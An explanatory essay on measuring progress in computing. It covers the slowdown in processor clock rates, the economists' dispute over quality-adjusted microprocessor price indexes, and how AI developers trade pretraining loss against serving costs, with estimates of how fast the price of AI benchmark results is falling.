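The National Research Council reached a similar view in 2011 with much more data. Its committee concluded that growth in single-processor performance had slowed sharply and would not recover in the foreseeable future. It estimated that performance had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and forecast only twofold growth per decade from then on.

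The National Research Council illustrated this with a graph titled as single-processor performance, but according to a note in the caption, the line shows clock rate. Elsewhere in the same volume, the council warned that the press and marketing departments had used clock rate as a proxy for performance, which could mislead. The factor of 100 also fits the benchmark results better than it fits clock rate, because a clock rate that grows by 40 percent a year rises only 29-fold in a decade. Because the forecast was for clock rate, it left out any gains from completing more instructions per cycle.

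The committee's conclusion still holds, because the benchmark results also show a marked slowdown after 2004. Its stronger language has proved less accurate. In places it wrote that performance had "stalled", and it warned that growth in computing would be "game over" unless parallel programming became widespread, and that other parts of the economy would then stall too. Parallel programming remained hard for ordinary software, but programmers found an enormous amount of work that can be done in parallel, in web services, graphics and the training of neural networks. The committee had said plainly that its warning was conditional, and had called for research to prevent that outcome.

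### Speed, throughput and energy since then

A current server chip shows how far clock rate and total throughput have diverged. AMD's EPYC 9965 has 192 cores and a listed clock rate of 2.25 gigahertz, 41 percent below that of Intel's fastest Pentium 4 in 2004. Together, its cores run through about 432 billion cycles a second, more than 100 times the Pentium's 3.8 billion, before counting any increase in the work done per cycle. The EPYC is also much bigger, more expensive and more power-hungry, so the ratio shows how much throughput a maker can now put in one package but is a poor guide to value for money or efficiency.

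The gain is also limited to work that divides well. SPEC, an industry body that maintains standard performance tests, measures the time to finish single tasks separately from the amount of work done per unit of time. In the single-task results SPEC lists for whole-number arithmetic in its 2026 tests, a server with one EPYC 9965 scores 7.47 and a server with two scores 8.46. The second server has twice as many cores, 384 instead of 192, but ran the tasks only 13 percent faster, even though the tests let a program spread over many cores where it can. The servers are different models from the same manufacturer, so other parts may account for some of the difference, but the result is close to what Sutter would have predicted.

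SPEC replaces its tests from time to time, so scores like these can't be compared directly with those from older tests. To draw a continuous line from 1985, the National Research Council had to estimate scores for old processors by applying scaling factors to their results on earlier tests. The line is accurate enough to show that growth slowed from more than 50 percent a year to a much lower rate, but not to show small differences between years.

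Energy per operation has kept falling, but more slowly than it used to. When voltage fell along with size, each generation cut the energy of switching a gate to $1/k^3$ of its previous value, or 36 percent. With voltage fixed, capacitance still shrinks, but the energy falls only to $1/k$, or 71 percent. Over four generations, the first rate gives a 57-fold improvement and the second a 4-fold one. Designers can also save energy in other ways, such as simpler cores and circuits built for a particular task, so the total improvement can be larger. SPEC's 2026 tests include an optional energy measurement, but neither of the two EPYC entries includes one.

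The end of voltage scaling therefore deprived chip makers of easy gains in energy efficiency as well as clock rate, though they kept improving throughput and fitting more transistors on each chip. An observer in 2005 would have been right to conclude from the flat clock rate that something important had gone wrong, but wrong to conclude that computers had stopped improving.

The slowdown was also partly a choice. Computer architects Srilatha Manne and Muntaquim Chowdhury wrote in the blog Computer Architecture Today that flagship processors from Intel and AMD had made only marginal gains in single-threaded speed over a decade. They attributed this mainly to limits on power. A typical server chip had a power budget of about 170 watts, of which about 100 went to the cores. Split among 16 or 32 cores, that left 3 to 6 watts for each, about the same as for a laptop core.

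Programs contain more instructions that could run at the same time than current cores find. Designers know how to find more of them, but the techniques raise power use faster than performance, and designers had been rejecting any feature that did so. Manne and Chowdhury estimated that single-threaded speed could be two to three times higher if designers relaxed that rule. Makers could have built chips with fewer, faster cores, but they served most of their customers better by dividing a fixed amount of heat among many cores.

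## How a price index missed falling chip prices

Price looks like a safer guide to progress in chips than clock rate, because buyers gain from cheaper computing whether it comes from faster clocks, more cores or better factories. The official US record of chip prices is the Producer Price Index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from what producers charge. In the index, microprocessor prices fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013.

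*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argues that most of this slowdown was a measurement error. It estimates that the *quality-adjusted price*, the price of a fixed amount of performance rather than of one product, still fell by 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Over those four years, computing that cost $100 would have fallen to about $11 by this estimate and to $78 by the official index. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) uses the same Intel price lists but concludes that the slowdown was real.

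### Following a product or pricing its performance

A *matched-model index* compares prices only for products on sale in both periods. If $n$ products qualify, the simplest version is the geometric mean of their price changes:

$$I = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{i,2}}{P_{i,1}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $P_{i,1}$ and $P_{i,2}$ are the prices of product $i$ in the two periods. Because the index only compares prices of the same chip, it does not count a better chip's higher price as a price increase.

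Suppose a chipmaker sells only one chip model, which costs $200 and scores 100 on a performance test. A year later it adds a new model, also at $200, that scores 150. A buyer who used to pay $2 a point can now pay $1.33, a third less.

If the maker cuts the old chip to $133 so that it stays worth buying, the matched-model index falls by a third, which is correct. If the maker leaves the old chip at $200, the index does not change, because the new chip has no price from the year before and so its extra performance never enters the calculation.

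A *hedonic index* avoids this problem by using a regression to relate a product's price to either its measured performance or technical characteristics such as clock rate and memory. It can then compare different products, so a new chip counts as soon as it goes on sale. The table shows each method's result in the example, assuming that a chip's value is proportional to its score.

| Index | Old chip cut to $133 | Old chip stays at $200 |
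|---|---|---|
| Matched-model | −33% | 0% |
| Hedonic, every chip on sale | −33% | −18% |
| Hedonic, newly introduced chips only | −33% | −33% |

When the old chip stays at $200, the two hedonic versions differ because one gives it as much weight as the new chip. The better figure is 33 percent if nobody buys the old chip any more, and 18 percent if it still sells as well as the new one. A statistician would want sales figures to choose between them, but Intel does not publish sales for individual models.

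### Intel stops cutting its list prices

Intel publishes list prices for processors in lots of 1,000. Byrne and colleagues found that every desktop processor Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share of chips with such a cut fell to about 60 percent for those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent for those from 2010 to 2012.

*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives a typical case from the later period. Intel introduced the i3-2100 in early 2011 at $120 and kept it at that price until withdrawing it two years later. Its replacement, the i3-3210, cost $117, ran at 3.2 gigahertz instead of 3.1 and had a power rating of 55 watts instead of 65. A strict matched-model index would have recorded no change, though the improvement it missed was fairly small for two years.

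An earlier draft, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), placed the whole change in pricing between 2003 and 2006. Flamm found price lists from 2008 and 2009 on which Intel had changed 35 to 40 percent of the prices of existing desktop chips, which suggests a slower shift. Intel's repricing of existing chips began to fade in the mid-2000s and nearly stopped only after 2010.

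Nobody outside Intel knows why it did this. Bloomberg View's *Breaking Moore's Law?* (2015) connects the change with Intel's gains over its competitor AMD, and suggests that Intel kept list prices high while negotiating discounts with some customers. List prices had differed from real ones before. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel's rebates to Dell alone came to $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. Intel may instead have charged full price for its older chips and accepted that few people would buy them.

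### The estimate from performance scores

Byrne and colleagues collected list prices for Intel's desktop processors from 2000 to 2013 and matched 177 models, roughly half of the total, to performance scores from SPEC. They then fitted this equation to each pair of neighbouring years:

$$\ln P_{it} = a + b \ln S_i + d\,D_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$P_{it}$ is the list price of chip $i$ in quarter $t$, and $S_i$ is its SPEC score. $D_t$ is 1 in the second year and 0 in the first, so its coefficient $d$ is the change in log price for a chip of the same performance. The estimated $d$ between 2010 and 2011 was −1.027. Since $e^{-1.027}$ is 0.36, the price of a given level of performance fell by 64 percent. Between 2012 and 2013 it fell by 22 percent.

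The preferred index uses each chip's prices only from its first four quarters on sale. Later list prices are unreliable because either Intel was giving growing discounts on older chips, so buyers paid less than the list price, or it wasn't, and hardly anyone would have bought them at that price. The index uses SPEC scores rather than technical characteristics because buyers want programs to run quickly and don't much care how a chip does it. This choice made a large difference to the estimated average annual fall in price after 2004.

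| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer Price Index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Performance scores, first year's prices (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Performance scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical characteristics, first year's prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The 2015 draft has nearly the same headline result, a fall of 43 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, against 8 percent in the official index. When the draft's index includes all prices, it falls by 22 percent a year, according to Bloomberg View. The preferred figure therefore changed little in revision, but in both versions it depends heavily on leaving out older chips' prices. It also depends on the drop between 2010 and 2011, which accounts for nearly half of the total fall from 2009 to 2013, measured in logarithms. In the other three years, the average fall is about 32 percent a year.

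Byrne and colleagues distrust the version built on technical characteristics because the chip quality it implies barely rises after 2004 and moves much like clock rate. The equation included seven characteristics, among them the number of cores, but clock rate seems to have dominated. If they are right, the model made chips look stagnant because of clock rate, years after Intel had stopped using clock rate to name them.

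A simple argument that chip prices were falling needs no regression. SPEC performance scores were still rising, so if the price of a given level of performance had stayed constant, new chips would have become more expensive. Instead, the average introductory list price of chips matched to SPEC scores fell by 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of slowing towards the end. The matched sample probably exaggerates the drop, because the average price of chips without SPEC scores fell more slowly, from $198 in 2000–2004 to $170 in 2010–2013. Averaged over both groups, introductory prices still roughly halved, although some of that may come from Intel offering more low-end models.

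Few people seem to have based a claim of stagnation on the official index alone. In a footnote on slowing economic growth, the 2015 draft lists writers such as Tyler Cowen, Robert Gordon and John Fernald, but it doesn't say that any of them relied on chip prices. Bloomberg View warned that faulty statistics could produce "illusions of stagnation" but didn't name anyone misled by the chip index. Flamm is the clearest example of someone who read the index as evidence of slowing innovation, and he had a good deal of other evidence.

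### Flamm's case that the slowdown was real

Flamm built his own hedonic index from Intel's list prices for 1996 to 2014. He used every desktop chip on each list, old or new, and compared each list with the next. He controlled for a dozen characteristics, including clock rate, cores, memory, power, graphics and design family. He also built indexes from the prices that internet retailers advertised from late 2001 to 2010. The table gives the annual fall in each index.

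| Period | Hedonic, list prices | Matched-model, list prices | Hedonic, retail prices | Producer Price Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001–Apr 2004 | 50% | 49% | 40% | 47% |
| Apr 2004–Jan 2006 | 10% | 11% | 5% | 25% |
| Jan 2006–Jan 2009 | 35% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| Jan 2009–Nov 2010 | 13% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| Nov 2010–Jul 2014 | 3.5% | 2% | – | 4% |

By these measures, prices fell quickly until 2004, unevenly for the rest of the decade and hardly at all after 2010. The official index could even have slightly overstated the decline at the end.

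Price declines slowed for other kinds of chip too. South Korea's export price index for DRAM, the main memory in computers, fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2 percent a year to 2016. For flash memory, which phones use for storage, the annual fall shrank from 27 to 13 percent. The 2015 draft had cited memory as a counterexample because DRAM price declines had not clearly slowed by then, but its data ended before most of this happened. Intel's list prices can't have distorted the memory figures, but reduced competition might have, because by 2011 three companies made 80 to 90 percent of all DRAM.

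Many firms design chips and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. Flamm cites a study by Byrne and two other economists in which the quality-adjusted price of foundries' work fell by 16 percent in 2005 but only 8 percent in 2010. From about 2012, several designers complained that the newest manufacturing process no longer made transistors cheaper. Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation of manufacturing process for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one.

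In 2012 Intel showed investors a cost per transistor that had fallen by about 30 percent a year in the early and middle 2000s and 18 percent a year after 2007. In 2015 it presented a new history in which the earlier declines were only 12 to 18 percent a year and the latest was faster. Flamm suspects that Intel had changed how it defined the measure, from the transistors on actual chips to a theoretical density. Intel also forecast a large cost reduction with its next process, which it expected in about 2017 but didn't ship until 2019. Even if the total reduction was as large as Intel had forecast, the delay lowered the annual rate of decline from 21 percent to under 10.

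These costs are more directly relevant to the general slowdown than to the dispute about Intel's prices from 2009 to 2013. Intel made far more copies of each design than its competitors, so it could spread the rising fixed costs of new processes over more chips. Flamm accepts that Intel's costs may therefore have fallen faster than other companies' costs.

### Where the two analyses part

Flamm and Byrne's group disagree about older chips' prices and about how to measure quality.

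Flamm tested whether Intel had begun giving hidden discounts on older chips by comparing list and retail prices for 163 desktop models sold between 2000 and 2010. If discounts had started to grow with a chip's age after 2006, retail prices should have dropped further below list prices as chips got older. He found no such change. But boxed processors for small computer makers and retailers were only about a fifth of Intel's shipments, and companies such as Dell negotiated their own terms. The retail data also end in 2010, just before list prices became nearly fixed.

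Limiting the index to a chip's first year also has a drawback. Intel typically took three to five quarters to build up production of a new processor, according to its own expert's evidence in a European antitrust case. Byrne and colleagues' preferred index therefore gives full weight to months when few people were buying the chip and none to some of its best-selling months.

The larger disagreement is about performance scores. In any regression of the form that Byrne and colleagues used, the estimated price change is

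$$d = \Delta\overline{\ln P} - b\,\Delta\overline{\ln S}$$

The first term is the change in the average log price, and the second is $b$ times the change in the average log score. The coefficient $b$ comes mostly from comparing cheap and expensive chips on sale at about the same time, and the equation then uses it to value improvements from one year to the next. If expensive chips have other attractions that the score doesn't measure, $b$ will be too high and the index will fall too fast.

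*A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2018), a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, gives the example of three Intel chips with two, four and eight cores, which cost $117, $339 and $999. They scored 73, 71 and 72 on SPEC's speed test, which times one task at a time, but 132, 183 and 328 on its rate test, which runs many tasks at once.

Sawyer and So repeated the calculation for 2009 to 2013 with first-year prices and changed only the measures of quality.

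| Measures of quality in the equation | Annual fall in price | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed score | 45% | 65% |
| SPEC rate score | 30% | 84% |
| Both scores and seven characteristics | 9% | 96% |

$b$ was about 2.9 with the speed score alone and about 1.6 with the rate score. If average scores rise by 15 percent in a year and average prices stay the same, the first value implies a 33 percent fall in quality-adjusted price and the second a 20 percent fall. Byrne and colleagues report that the rate score gave very similar results to the speed score. This is hard to reconcile with the table, and neither paper resolves the difference.

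Sawyer and So also tried all 512 combinations of their nine measures. The average fall was 14 percent a year, and the equation with only the speed score gave the largest. That result could still be right, since many of the 512 equations leave out performance altogether. But the estimate drops by a third when one SPEC score replaces another, so it is weak evidence that nothing had slowed.

Flamm adds that a chip's characteristics affect what it costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so they belong in the equation even if SPEC measures speed perfectly. He illustrates this with a simulated market in which prices actually fall by $10. The full equation gives the correct figure, but an equation with speed alone gives a fall of $75. The simulation shows that such an error can be large, but it doesn't show that the error was large for Intel.

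A regression with many characteristics can also fail to separate their effects. In the nine-measure equation, the measures overlap so much that the coefficient on the speed score is negative in every pair of years, as if buyers would pay less for a faster chip. Flamm argues that this overlap doesn't harm the estimate of $d$. That is correct as long as the change from one year to the next isn't also closely correlated with the characteristics.

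Flamm's own index probably misses the extra value that new chip families offer. His equation gives each design family a separate constant, which absorbs that value when Intel introduces the family. The estimated price change then comes only from families that were already on sale. If Intel holds their prices, the index hardly moves, and neither would a matched-model index. This may partly explain why Flamm's hedonic and matched-model indexes stay so close together, and it makes his 3.5 percent figure a doubtful guide to the years after 2010.

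A cruder comparison avoids both problems. Adams and Sawyer report that Intel processors costing $200 to $299 had an average score of 3,484 on PassMark, another performance test, in early 2009 and 11,221 in late 2019. If the average price within that band stayed the same, the cost of a PassMark point fell by about 10 percent a year. This period is longer than the one in dispute, and the figure understates the gain to buyers who would pay a large premium for speed. Even so, 10 percent is much closer to the estimates that use many characteristics than to 42 percent.

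### What the statisticians changed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics accepted that its method was flawed. *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) explains that the Bureau has used a hedonic equation for desktop processors since January 2018. The equation always includes the PassMark score, and each quarter the statisticians add whichever characteristics best predict the prices of chips not used to fit it. The first estimate was a 0.7 percent rise for the quarter.

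Sawyer and So calculated that, with a similar method, the old microprocessor index would have fallen by a total of 39 percent from 2009 instead of 31. The bureau stopped publishing that index in 2015. They adjusted only desktop chips, so a full correction would probably have been larger. On this evidence, the official index missed part of the fall in prices after Intel changed its pricing, but most of the slowdown in price declines was real.

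NBER's *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015) points out that the official price of computing equipment was also falling slowly by historical standards, which is odd if the processors inside were getting cheaper as fast as the 42 percent figure implies. Byrne and colleagues suspect that the computer index is faulty too. They may be right, since about 90 percent of new PCs sold in the United States by 2015 were imports, and statisticians have much poorer information about the quality of imports.

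To settle the size of the error, economists would need the prices that large customers actually paid and the number of each chip that Intel sold. Even those figures would not measure engineering progress directly, because a price includes the seller's profit. Flamm notes that Intel set out to raise its margins from about 2010, when AMD had become a much weaker competitor, and had some success. Price declines may therefore have slowed partly because Intel kept more of the gains for itself.

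## Why AI developers do not aim for the lowest loss

An AI developer that sells access to a model pays for the computation behind every answer, whereas the buyer of a processor, not its maker, pays for the electricity to run it. Larger models generally predict text better but cost more to run per token. A developer therefore has a reason to stop short of the lowest pretraining loss it could reach and use the computation for something else.

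### How loss depends on size and data

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described the resulting losses with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from the limited amount of text.

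DeepMind's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original software had stopped before reaching the best fit and that rounding had made the published values worse. Their estimates are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

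DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion. For a model like that, the formula gives

$$L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974$$

Training can reduce only the last two terms, which add up to 0.157. If a developer splits its training computation between model size and amount of text in the best way, their sum shrinks in proportion to computation raised to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or about −0.18. Ten times as much computation would lower the loss only from 1.974 to 1.921. Halving the sum would take about 49 times as much computation.

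### Paying for every answer

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and serving it takes about two. If users will have the model process $S$ tokens over its lifetime, counting both what they send and what they get back, the total computation is

$$C = 6ND + 2NS$$

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) looked for the $N$ and $D$ that minimise this total for a chosen loss.

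Suppose the developer makes the model 1 percent smaller. Every token becomes 1 percent cheaper, in training and in serving, so the developer saves 1 percent of $C$. The loss rises slightly, and bringing it back down takes about $r$ percent more training text, where

$$r = \frac{\alpha A/N^{\alpha}}{\beta B/D^{\beta}}$$

The extra text adds $r$ percent to the training bill, $6ND$. Shrinking the model pays until the added cost equals the saving, which happens when

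$$r = 1 + \frac{S}{3D}$$

If nobody will use the model, $S$ is zero and the best design has $r = 1$. Chinchilla comes close, with $r = 1.03$. As $S$ grows, the best design becomes a smaller model trained on more text. Sardana and colleagues found the best sizes numerically, because the equations have no closed-form solution when $S$ is above zero.

The table applies the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues to three models, each with a loss of 1.974. Computation is in units of $10^{23}$ operations, and the model that needs the least computation in each column is in bold.

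| Parameters | Training tokens | Training only | With 1 trillion tokens served | With 10 trillion served | With 100 trillion served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | **5.9** | **7.3** | 19.9 | 145.9 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | **14.7** | 77.7 |
| 17.5 billion | 29.4 trillion | 30.8 | 31.2 | 34.3 | **65.8** |

The 35-billion-parameter model costs 30 percent more to train than the 70-billion one but half as much to run, so it becomes cheaper overall after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. At 9.4 trillion served tokens, it satisfies the condition for $r$, so it is the cheapest size. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough, because the error from the model's size alone would exceed 0.157.

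A developer that switched from the 70-billion-parameter model to the 35-billion one would have used 30 percent more training computation to reach the same loss. It could instead have used that extra computation to lower the loss by about 0.007. An outsider looking at a chart of loss against computation would think the developer had wasted money, though it had halved its running costs.

Sardana and colleagues give similar examples, using DeepMind's constants. A developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can reduce its total computation by 17 percent by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, it can reduce the total by 28 percent with a 13.6-billion-parameter model.

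The break-even point depends heavily on the constants. With DeepMind's original, unrounded values, the 35-billion model would need only about 2.6 trillion training tokens and would take less compute even to train. Those values implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's two other methods and the ratio it used for Chinchilla. The corrected constants bring the ratio back to about 20, but they come from much smaller models than those in the table, and most of those smaller models were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter.

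Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter to see what happens at high ratios. Loss kept falling across this range, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the table uses nearly 1,700 tokens per parameter, so it would probably need more text than the formula suggests. The 35-billion-parameter model uses 104, so the error is probably smaller, but its true break-even point may also be later than 2.5 trillion.

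The calculation also assumes that the developer can forecast how much people will use the model, and that people will use two models equally if they have the same loss. Sardana and colleagues note that people may use a smaller model more because it can answer faster.

Developers train small models for a long time. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than DeepMind's rule would recommend. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models are now up to 100 times overtrained by that standard, to save computation both in serving users and in reinforcement learning. They don't show how they got the figure. The second motive makes sense, because a model in reinforcement learning has to generate many attempts, and a small model needs less computation for each token.

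### Taking an improvement as lower cost

The constants in the loss formula apply to one way of building models at one point in time. Better training methods and cleaner text lower the loss for a given $N$ and $D$, much as better batteries moved the lantern makers' frontier outward.

Patel and Han tried to measure this movement. They trained small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public collections of text, both taken from each year between 2019 and 2025. They could not compare the models by loss, because the training text differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models used at most $10^{19}$ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than those in the table. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection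 of text matters less for large models.

Suppose a new recipe reduces both removable terms of the loss by 10 percent. A developer that had been training the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens could train another model of the same size and report a loss of 1.958 instead of 1.974. Or it could keep the loss and the amount of text the same and shrink the model to about 40 billion parameters, which would reduce the computation for both training and serving by about 43 percent.

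In the first case, the loss falls by less than 1 percent. In the second, it doesn't fall at all, and the model costs only slightly more than half as much to run. Small differences in loss can matter a lot to users, and Sardana and colleagues found that the same fall in loss raised test accuracy more when the loss was already low. But a developer with too few chips to serve its customers could reasonably prefer the cheaper model.

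### Computation outside pretraining

OpenAI's earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the generation before. GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5.

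Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, attributes the change mainly to post-training. Developers had typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively, and tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, but tripling post-training would cost only another $4 million, so a developer would choose to triple post-training.

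In the same illustration, a developer could match the older model's performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training. Epoch AI describes this tenfold saving as a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

Pretraining was still improving models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining computation from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pretraining computation of GPT-4, did at least as well as that relationship predicted. One company's models are an unreliable guide to another's, but the result suggests that OpenAI could still improve performance with more pretraining and had found a cheaper way to do so.

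OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the suitable training tasks and the computing power for all the experiments needed, while it faced strong competition, especially in coding. A smaller model would also be cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered. OpenAI could still have got a small model by training a large one first and then training the small one to imitate it. Serving costs therefore explain long training runs like Llama 3's better than they explain GPT-5.

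It is also not settled how much reinforcement learning improves models for the money spent. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that it scales much worse than pretraining or longer reasoning, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Ord could be right about large amounts of reinforcement learning even if the first few million dollars were very well spent. Epoch AI itself expected the cheap gains to run out. It cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of the cost of pretraining would match it within eight months. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5. The faster fall in OpenAI's losses since early 2026 would fit a return to larger pretraining runs, though better methods could also have produced it.

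These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's projections that the company's computation for research and development cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even with a smaller final run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went on experiments, not on final training runs or serving users. An outsider who divided a company's improvement in loss by its total computing bill would be counting a great deal of computation that was not used to train the model.

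Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Customers help pay these bills through subscriptions and per-token charges. In return they want useful work at a tolerable price, so a lower loss is valuable to the developer only if it helps provide that.

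### How fast a fixed result gets cheaper

If developers have been using their gains to cut costs, the price of a given result should have fallen. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, measured this price on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. For each benchmark, it picked a score and found the cheapest way to reach it at successive dates. From 2023, the price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

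*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

Prices in that example fell faster than average. They fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. They also fell fastest for scores that models had only just reached, by 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for something no competitor offers. If so, part of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins, not technical progress. A reader, Nils Lehr, raised the opposite worry in a comment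 on the summary. AI companies have been losing investors' money, and prices below cost would make the technology look cheaper than it is.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) offer a partial check in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, and estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

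They then repeated the estimate for open-weight models alone, because any company can host these and competition should keep margins thin. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they still found a threefold improvement each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Margins and cheaper chips therefore seem to account for some of the fall in price but not most of it.

The choice of index method matters as much here as it did for microprocessors. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built matched-model and hedonic indexes from 21,024 list prices, measuring quality with a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7 percent a year and the hedonic index by about 40 percent. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they sold a better one for about the same amount, as Intel did with its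 later processors, and a matched-model index misses most of the resulting fall in quality-adjusted prices.

| Source | What it prices | Models it counts | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Reaching a fixed benchmark score | The cheapest at each date | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark, at equal scores | Those no earlier model beat on both score and cost | 5- to 10-fold |
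| Zhu | A token, at equal capability | All benchmarked models on sale | 1.7-fold |

Much of the spread comes from which models each study includes. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score saves far more than the average list price suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the fall in price was smaller by almost a factor of two. Zhu's index also prices tokens instead of finished answers, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens per answer. Even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than other studies had found, but those studies covered a different period.

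Zhu's figure is uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 59 percent a year, half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also suspected that questions from six benchmarks had leaked into training data. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of the three statistical methods. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which benchmarks measure less reliably than which model is better.

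### Whether the best results cost more

The price of a given level of quality can fall while the price of the best available quality rises. Suppose this year's best model costs $1 per task. Next year, another model does the same task for 10 cents, and a new best model costs $5 per task but can do tasks the old one could not. A customer who is happy with this year's quality saves 90 percent, while a customer who always buys the best model pays five times as much.

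Gundlach and colleagues found in the same data that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling while the cost of running leading models on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Leading models cost more to run because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Part of the rise in benchmark scores therefore came from developers or their customers spending more.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, the second rate was about half the first. The difference was much smaller for competition mathematics and for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, though they had only 19 models for SWE-bench Verified. These are correlations, and a more expensive model may be better for reasons unrelated to its price. But the result suggests that a chart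 of top scores, like one of pretraining loss, can mislead about technical progress, here by making it look faster than it was.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This horizon has grown exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the cost of using AI to do an hour's worth of human work was growing too. If so, AI might become able to do long tasks well before anyone could afford to use it for them.

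METR published a chart of the time horizon each model reached at different levels of spending. Ord divided spending by horizon to get an hourly rate, then found each model's lowest rate. These lowest rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. The rate climbed steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

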